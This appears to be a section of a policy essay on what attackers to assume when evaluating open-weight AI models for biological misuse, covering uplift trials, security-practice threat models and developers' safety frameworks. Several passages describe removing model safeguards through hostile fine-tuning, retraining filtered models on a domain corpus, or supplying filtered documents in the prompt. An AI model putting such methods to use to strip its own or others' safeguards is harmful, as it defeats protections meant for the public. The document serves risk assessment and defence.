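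*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a different kind of test, in which OpenAI had two leading experts in pandemic science try a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They gave it short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might, and found it weak at coming up with new biological threats. This is useful expert opinion, but without a comparison group it does not measure what the model adds for anyone.

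### When people already have the right paper

One problem set in Zhang and colleagues' study comes closer than the others to the situation of an attacker with a corpus, because every participant received the published paper on which the task was based. The internet group scored 0.582 on this set and the AI group 0.534, a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group scored higher on the other seven sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper explains the different result on this set, because participants only had to interpret the right source and didn't have to search for it.

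This is the closest public evidence available for the claim that someone with the data gains little from the model. But the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for human participants, and some models refused to help. The researchers also didn't give the models the paper. Nobody did the same task without the paper, so the result could have more to do with the task than with the paper. One paper is also much easier to read than a corpus of thousands, where a model might help a person find what matters.

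The rest of Zhang and colleagues' results are evidence against the broader claim that public access to the literature is enough to make uplift small. Their novices could search the same literature with or without AI, but they were more than three times as accurate with it. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a model's help just because the information is already on the internet, since that information may take hours to find and a novice may not recognise it.

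The trials' implications for experts are less clear. If expertise leaves little for a model to add, gains should shrink as people know more. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than less expert participants, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In its work on chemical risks, Anthropic found that people with more expertise gained more from Mythos 5. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that experts in one field may use AI to work in a neighbouring one.

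On the other hand, the crop exercises suggest that a model can help a non-specialist more than a specialist, which fits the claim. Both patterns could be true, because a specialist may get better answers by asking better questions and still gain less on a task they could have done anyway.

Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its model Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is true even of someone with an expert library, the claim is wrong for models of this generation. Anthropic bases the statement on its assessments of the model's capabilities. The human trials it has described compare the model with the internet or with nothing, but not with a good private collection of papers, the relevant alternative here.

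The claim therefore remains plausible for people who have the right documents and understand them, but the trials give little reason to extend it to people who are merely able to find them. A novice who has copied someone else's corpus is somewhere in between. The test with the supplied paper suggests that this novice might gain little from AI help on a narrow task, and the laboratory trial suggests that they would often fail at the practical work anyway, at least with mid-2025 models.

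### The missing trial

No public trial appears to have given participants a corpus chosen by experts, or tested an open-weight model that someone had retrained on one. Reflection's small trial compared novices who used its model Beam with novices who used Kimi K3, so it can't show what either would add to a good library. The quantity at the centre of this debate, for a given type of attacker, is

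P(success with the corpus and the retrained model) − P(success with the corpus alone),

and nobody has published a measurement of it.

Existing trials roughly indicate the most help a retrained model could give, but only for people without a corpus. Retraining a filtered model mostly restores information that an unfiltered model of the same quality would contain, so the retrained model is unlikely to be much more helpful than the unfiltered one. If an unfiltered model adds little for someone with the internet, a retrained model of the same generation probably adds little too. The exception would be a corpus with unpublished results that no general model was trained on.

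Existing trials don't show whether an AI model is less useful to people who already have the relevant documents, but researchers could test this in a harmless field, such as a branch of plant science. They would randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus an expert corpus, then give half of each group an ordinary AI model and compare how much it helped in each. A further group, given the corpus and a filtered model retrained on it, would show what the retraining adds. The researchers would need to run the whole trial separately for novices and experts, because the claim implies different results for them.

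Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. For a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, that is about 290 people in each group, nearly four times as many as Active Site had. The invented expert in the earlier example, whose chance of success rose from 20 to 22 per cent with a retrained model, is much harder to study. Detecting that gain would take about 6,500 experts in each group.

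No laboratory trial will recruit 13,000 experts. Researchers could learn more from fewer people by measuring how long the work takes or how good each plan is, as Anthropic's graders did with the crop plans. But the researchers would then have to guess how much faster work or a better plan raises the chance of success.

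## How security practice sets assumptions about an attacker

A developer that wants to release a model next month cannot wait for a trial with hundreds of people in each group. It has to choose what kind of attacker to test against and justify that choice. People who design ciphers, guard nuclear plants or certify bank cards have made this kind of choice for decades, usually without good data on who might attack.

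### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. One was that a system must stay secure even if the enemy captures it, so only the key has to be secret. An army can change a key in minutes, but it may need years to replace a cipher after a clerk defects or a machine goes missing. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the idea to "the enemy knows the system".

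Developers of open-weight models have to accept this principle, since they hand the system to everyone. It also implies that safeguards such as filters and tamper-resistant training methods should still work against someone who knows exactly how the developer built them.

Kerckhoffs's principle concerns an attacker's knowledge of the system under attack. People often mistakenly use it to assume that the attacker has everything else too, including a domain corpus. A collection of specialist papers is not part of the model, so whether an attacker has one is a separate factual question.

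Cryptographers keep these assumptions apart. Having granted that the attacker knows the cipher, they still specify what data the attacker holds. It may be only intercepted messages, or intercepted messages plus the original text of some of them. A stronger attacker can choose texts and see how they come out in cipher. Cryptographers limit computing power as well. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, so an attacker who tried a trillion of them every second would need

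3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ 10¹² = 3.4 × 10²⁶ seconds

to try them all, which is about ten billion billion years.

Designers now usually want a cipher to withstand even an attacker who can choose some of the texts it processes. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but real attackers have had such data. In the Second World War, British codebreakers could often guess part of a German message, such as a routine weather report, and the air force sometimes laid mines at a chosen spot so that the Germans would report that position in cipher. Protecting against such attackers also places almost no burden on a cipher's users.

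Neither reason applies neatly to a filtered language model. There is little record of attackers having a hazardous training corpus, and a developer that assumes they have one may withhold a useful model. The first reason applies very well to protein models, because the sequences are public.

### Attack trees

Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, popularised attack trees in a 1999 article. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and lists the ways of reaching it underneath. In Schneier's example, the goal is to open a safe, and the options include picking the lock, learning the combination and cutting through the door. The analyst then estimates what each step costs, or whether it takes special skill or equipment. To find the cost of reaching the goal, the analyst adds up the steps that must be done together and uses the cheapest option wherever the attacker has a choice.

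Suppose the goal is a model that knows a subject its developer filtered out. In this invented example, retraining takes a corpus for $20,000, computing for $170 and hired help for $5,000. The attacker could also use a copy that someone else has already retrained. The cost of reaching the goal is then

min($20,000 + $170 + $5,000, price of a ready-made copy).

While no such copy exists, the attacker has to spend $25,170. Once somebody gives one away, the cost falls to nearly nothing.

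An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal and rates the routes to it. Schneier then compares the routes with particular attackers, who differ in money, skill, access and willingness to take risks. The method's main weakness is that analysts can only rate the routes they think of. An analyst who listed only ways to fine-tune a filtered model would miss the attacker who puts the filtered-out documents in the prompt.

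### The design basis threat

Nuclear security planning starts with a description of the attacker. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments to write a design basis threat, which officially describes the attacker a protected site must be able to withstand. The IAEA published its guidance in 2009 and revised it in 2021. Authorities first use intelligence and past incidents to assess who might steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant, considering attackers' motives, numbers, weapons, technical skills, money and help from insiders. They then decide which of these capabilities a site's operator must plan for, and review that decision regularly.

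The attacker defined in official rules can be weaker than the worst one imaginable, because the state takes responsibility for defending against stronger attackers. US rules, for example, do not require the operator of a nuclear power station to defend it against a foreign government. The operator accepts the official definition of the attacker and designs defences against it.

AI developers mostly write their own description of the attacker, which creates a conflict of interest. In a similar case from nuclear security, the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that staff at the nuclear regulator had removed some weapons from a draft design basis threat, the description of attackers that plants must defend against, after the industry objected. The office warned that the removals made the regulator appear to have considered what the industry thought it could feasibly defend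 against, and not just what terrorists might do. An AI company that wants to release a model has the same incentive as the power companies to leave out threats that are hard to defend against, and no regulator sets the description for it.

The division of labour is also harder to apply to open-weight models. A developer could reasonably decide that its filter need not stop a state weapons programme, since filtering does little against an attacker with such good data. But a government cannot guard every copy of a published model the way it can reinforce the guard at a power station.

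### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Evaluators rate the difficulty of an attack by assigning points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it, and equipment that the attack requires. In version 3.1 of the evaluation method, an attack with up to 9 points requires "basic" attack potential, 10 to 13 points "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", and 20 to 24 "high".

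These evaluators score how much an attack requires knowing about the system, rather than simply assuming the attacker knows it. They give an attack more points if it requires secrets that only a few of the developer's staff know. For an open-weight model, knowledge and access would usually score zero, so the total would depend on time, expertise and equipment.

This scale shows how much the assumption about data matters, although it was not designed for language models. Suppose an attacker who already has a corpus needs a week, some proficiency and ordinary rented equipment. The scale gives 1 point for the week and 3 for the proficiency, a total of 4, which is "basic". An attacker who uses the same model and training run but has to build the corpus might need three months (10 points) and experts in both biology and machine learning (8 points), a total of 18, which is "moderate".

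The scale does not score outside data as a separate factor. It counts the data only through the time and expertise needed to collect it, so an attacker who copies a finished corpus benefits from that work without doing it.

Smart-card evaluators score the effort of working out an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, and they assume that a different person may repeat it using the first person's instructions. For a filtered model, the equivalent would be one group that builds the corpus and retrains the model, and many people who only have to download the result.

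### RAND's five levels

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) sorted attackers on AI companies into five levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The weakest attacker is roughly one capable person with several days and up to $1,000. The second has several weeks and $10,000. The third is comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and the fourth to a hundred people with a year, $10 million and a state's resources. The fifth is about a thousand people with years to work and up to $1 billion. For each level, the report describes the security a company would need to stop that attacker.

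RAND assumes that the weights are secret and worth stealing. Once a developer publishes them, all five attackers can get them for free, so the levels no longer indicate who can get the model. They also don't indicate who has a corpus or could understand one.

### The argument over realistic attackers in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have disagreed about what to assume about attackers since they started studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. Many early studies assumed that the attacker could only make changes to an image that were too small for a person to notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real situations in which an attacker would face that restriction and found no compelling ones. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop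 sign can cover the sign or knock it over.

They criticized researchers for making the attacker unrealistically sophisticated in one respect and unrealistically constrained in another. Researchers who study tampering could make the same mistake, for example by assuming that an attacker has an expert corpus and a good training team but cannot give the model any documents to read.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is mainly about the opposite error, testing a defence against attackers who are too weak. Carlini and colleagues want researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Citing Kerckhoffs, they recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, but they treat capabilities separately and expect researchers to limit them. Cryptographers draw the same distinction, and it doesn't support the idea that the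 attacker automatically has every dataset.

They also give reasons for worst-case testing that do not depend on a real attacker. A researcher may want to know how badly a system can fail, or how far it falls short of human performance. So a developer can test a model with the best corpus it can find without believing that many attackers have one as good. The developer makes a mistake only if it then reports the result as a forecast of what attackers will do.

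In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked at what attackers do in practice. Gradients can be used to calculate the most efficient way to alter an input. The researchers examined phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector and found simple tricks, such as cropping or blurring a company's logo. They want threat models to include the costs to both attacker and defender, and to cover the whole system around a model.

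Their evidence is less useful for bioweapons. Phishing is common enough that researchers can study thousands of attacks and learn what is typical. Bioweapons cases are too rare for that, and the typical attacker matters less when one success could be a catastrophe. But their point about effort still applies, because an attacker with an easier route has no reason to spend months on a corpus.

Work on tampering supports Carlini and colleagues in assuming a skilled and persistent attacker. Developers have often reported that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. But Hossain and colleagues cite an observation by Casper and colleagues that even the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. These results do not show which documents an attacker has.

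Hossain and colleagues also considered the attacker's circumstances and goals when choosing and adapting attacks for open-weight models. Some attacks originally hid a little harmful data among harmless examples to get past a company's checks. Someone with a downloaded model faces no such checks, so the team left out the harmless examples. They also excluded attacks that badly damaged the model's general abilities, because a model can comply with every request and still be too impaired to help anyone.

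### Whom the leading developers name

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has chemical and biological thresholds for two kinds of attacker. The first is individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known weapons. The second is a well-resourced team that wants a new weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. These thresholds are from version 3.4, which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December.

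A footnote gives an example of such a team, a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic says it means teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". A model crosses the threshold if it can replace the specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit from perhaps a few hundred people in the world. Anthropic therefore assumes that the team has money and good scientists but lacks the rarest expertise. Aum Shinrikyo fitted much of this description.

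In May 2025 Anthropic decided that the security standard for its novice threshold need not cover sophisticated insiders. It explained that the danger came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a widely shared trick for bypassing safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. In its view, the few employees who might be able to steal the model did not change the risk much. That reasoning suits a closed model, but an open release gives many people a model without safeguards from the start, or at least one whose safeguards they can remove.

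OpenAI also assumes that the main attacker is a novice. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. For the High threshold, which OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, the framework compares the help novices get from a model with the help they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. At the Critical threshold, a model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making one without human intervention.

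OpenAI's framework is still the April 2025 version. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a replacement was coming. In September OpenAI was still applying the existing framework, and it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

OpenAI comes closest to specifying what the attacker can do to a model. It wants its tests to approximate what the attacker in its threat model could get out of the system, including by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". But its biological threshold is about the person who receives help, who may not be the person who fine-tunes the model. The test of gpt-oss assumed that an expert did the fine-tuning, but applied a threshold about help to novices. The framework seems to allow this combination, though it does not require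 it.

OpenAI's High threshold is also unclear about how many novices a model has to help. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of them or all of them. If ten million people had the right background, a figure invented for illustration, 0.01 per cent would be a thousand capable users, which might be far too many for an open-weight model.

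OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sorts models into three tiers. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the lowest tier includes models that provide "minor uplift" or lower "barriers to experts". The middle tier covers novices and known threats, while the top tier includes experts and new threats. The framework therefore gives little weight to modest help for an expert who wants to make a known weapon.

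Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and its misuse risks include weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The September 2025 version described misuse as threat actors using the critical capabilities of deployed or stolen models to cause harm. Its main weapons threshold concerned actors with low to medium resources, a broader category than novices, since a group with medium resources could include trained biologists.

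The three companies describe attackers mainly by education, expertise or resources. Anthropic and OpenAI do not specify in their thresholds what training data the attacker has. That omission matters little for a closed model, but the data is a basic fact about anyone who attacks a filtered open-weight model. Two developers could both test against "a novice" but disagree about whether someone with a good corpus has already retrained the model for that novice.

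They also use different baselines. OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons compares with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so both measure something close to the total effect of modern AI. For gpt-oss, however, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to what the model added to existing technology, because the company could do so little after publication. The inability to recall a model could instead be a reason to give more weight to its total effect, which will last after today's rival models have become irrelevant.

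Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. These rules make it harder to obscure a large total risk by reporting only the small amount a model adds, though they don't settle which baseline is right.

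### What NIST asks developers to state

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives voluntary guidance on which attackers to consider in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, whose second public draft appeared in January 2025. NIST asks developers to profile possible threats before they deploy a model, including who might misuse it, for what task, and with what resources and expertise. It also asks them to estimate how much the model would add to what those people can already do.

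NIST's guidance is close to what Carlini and colleagues ask of researchers, and to the profiles that Zhang proposed for safety policies. A developer could follow it conscientiously without ever mentioning a corpus, since "resources" can mean money, staff or computers, or could use the same heading to state which documents its imagined attacker has and why. NIST leaves these assumptions to the developer, whereas a nuclear regulator would set them.

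### Matching the attacker to the question

None of these methods justifies one assumption about data for every attacker. They suggest that the developer should first decide what it wants to find out. It should assume a very good corpus if it wants to know the worst that anyone could do with the weights. But when it is estimating how many people could do harm, that assumption ignores one of the main differences between them, which is how good their data is.

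The hardest case is when a skilled party retrains a model and novices use it, because a test that describes only the skilled party or only the novices will mislead. Websites that host the retrained model matter too. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* considers how mistakes by distributors, developers and governments could contribute to an attack.

The table applies this to the attackers discussed so far. The second and fifth columns are judgements, often based on thin evidence, and concern language models unless otherwise noted.

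| Attacker | Is it justified to assume a domain corpus? (judgement) | Evidence | Release question that the assumption answers | What it implies for marginal uplift (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice working alone | Usually not. For protein models, yes, because the sequences are public | Maiwald and colleagues restored filtered protein models with public data. No study has tested whether novices can build a good text corpus | What could an untrained person do with the released model once its refusals are gone? | Possibly large on written tasks, but uncertain in the laboratory. A corpus that the novice cannot understand reduces it little |
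| Novice using a model that a skilled party retrained | Yes for the retrainer. The novice needs no corpus | People share thousands of models without refusals, but nobody has measured how often they share models that took a corpus to make | What happens if one capable group publishes an altered copy? | Compare the novice with and without the retrained model. The total could exceed everyone else's if publication is likely |
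| Trained individual or small group | Uncertain. A small corpus is plausible, a large expert one less so | Glarou and Jaggi's small models recovered with about a novel's worth of text, while O'Brien and colleagues' resisted a far larger corpus. Al-Qaeda had some literature but struggled to find specialists | Does filtering hold back people who have some skill but no institution behind them? | Probably moderate, and larger outside their own field |
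| Large, wealthy group | Plausible, if it can judge the documents | Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and people who stole company files, but no suitable specialist for its biological work | Could the most capable non-state attackers make the model dangerous? | Depends on whether the model supplies expertise the group lacks. It would not fix bad management |
| Insider | Yes, within the insider's own field | Laboratory staff have legitimate access to unpublished results. The 2001 anthrax letters may be an example, though the case never reached court | Does the model help someone who already has data, equipment and colleagues? | Probably small in the insider's own field, and possibly larger in neighbouring ones |
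| State programme | Yes for an established one. A new one may have documents but few people who understand them | The Soviet programme had extensive records and specialists, while Iraq lacked staff with the right expertise | What is the most that anyone could get out of the weights? | Probably small in relative terms for an experienced programme, but a small gain could still do great harm. Larger for a state without its own experts |
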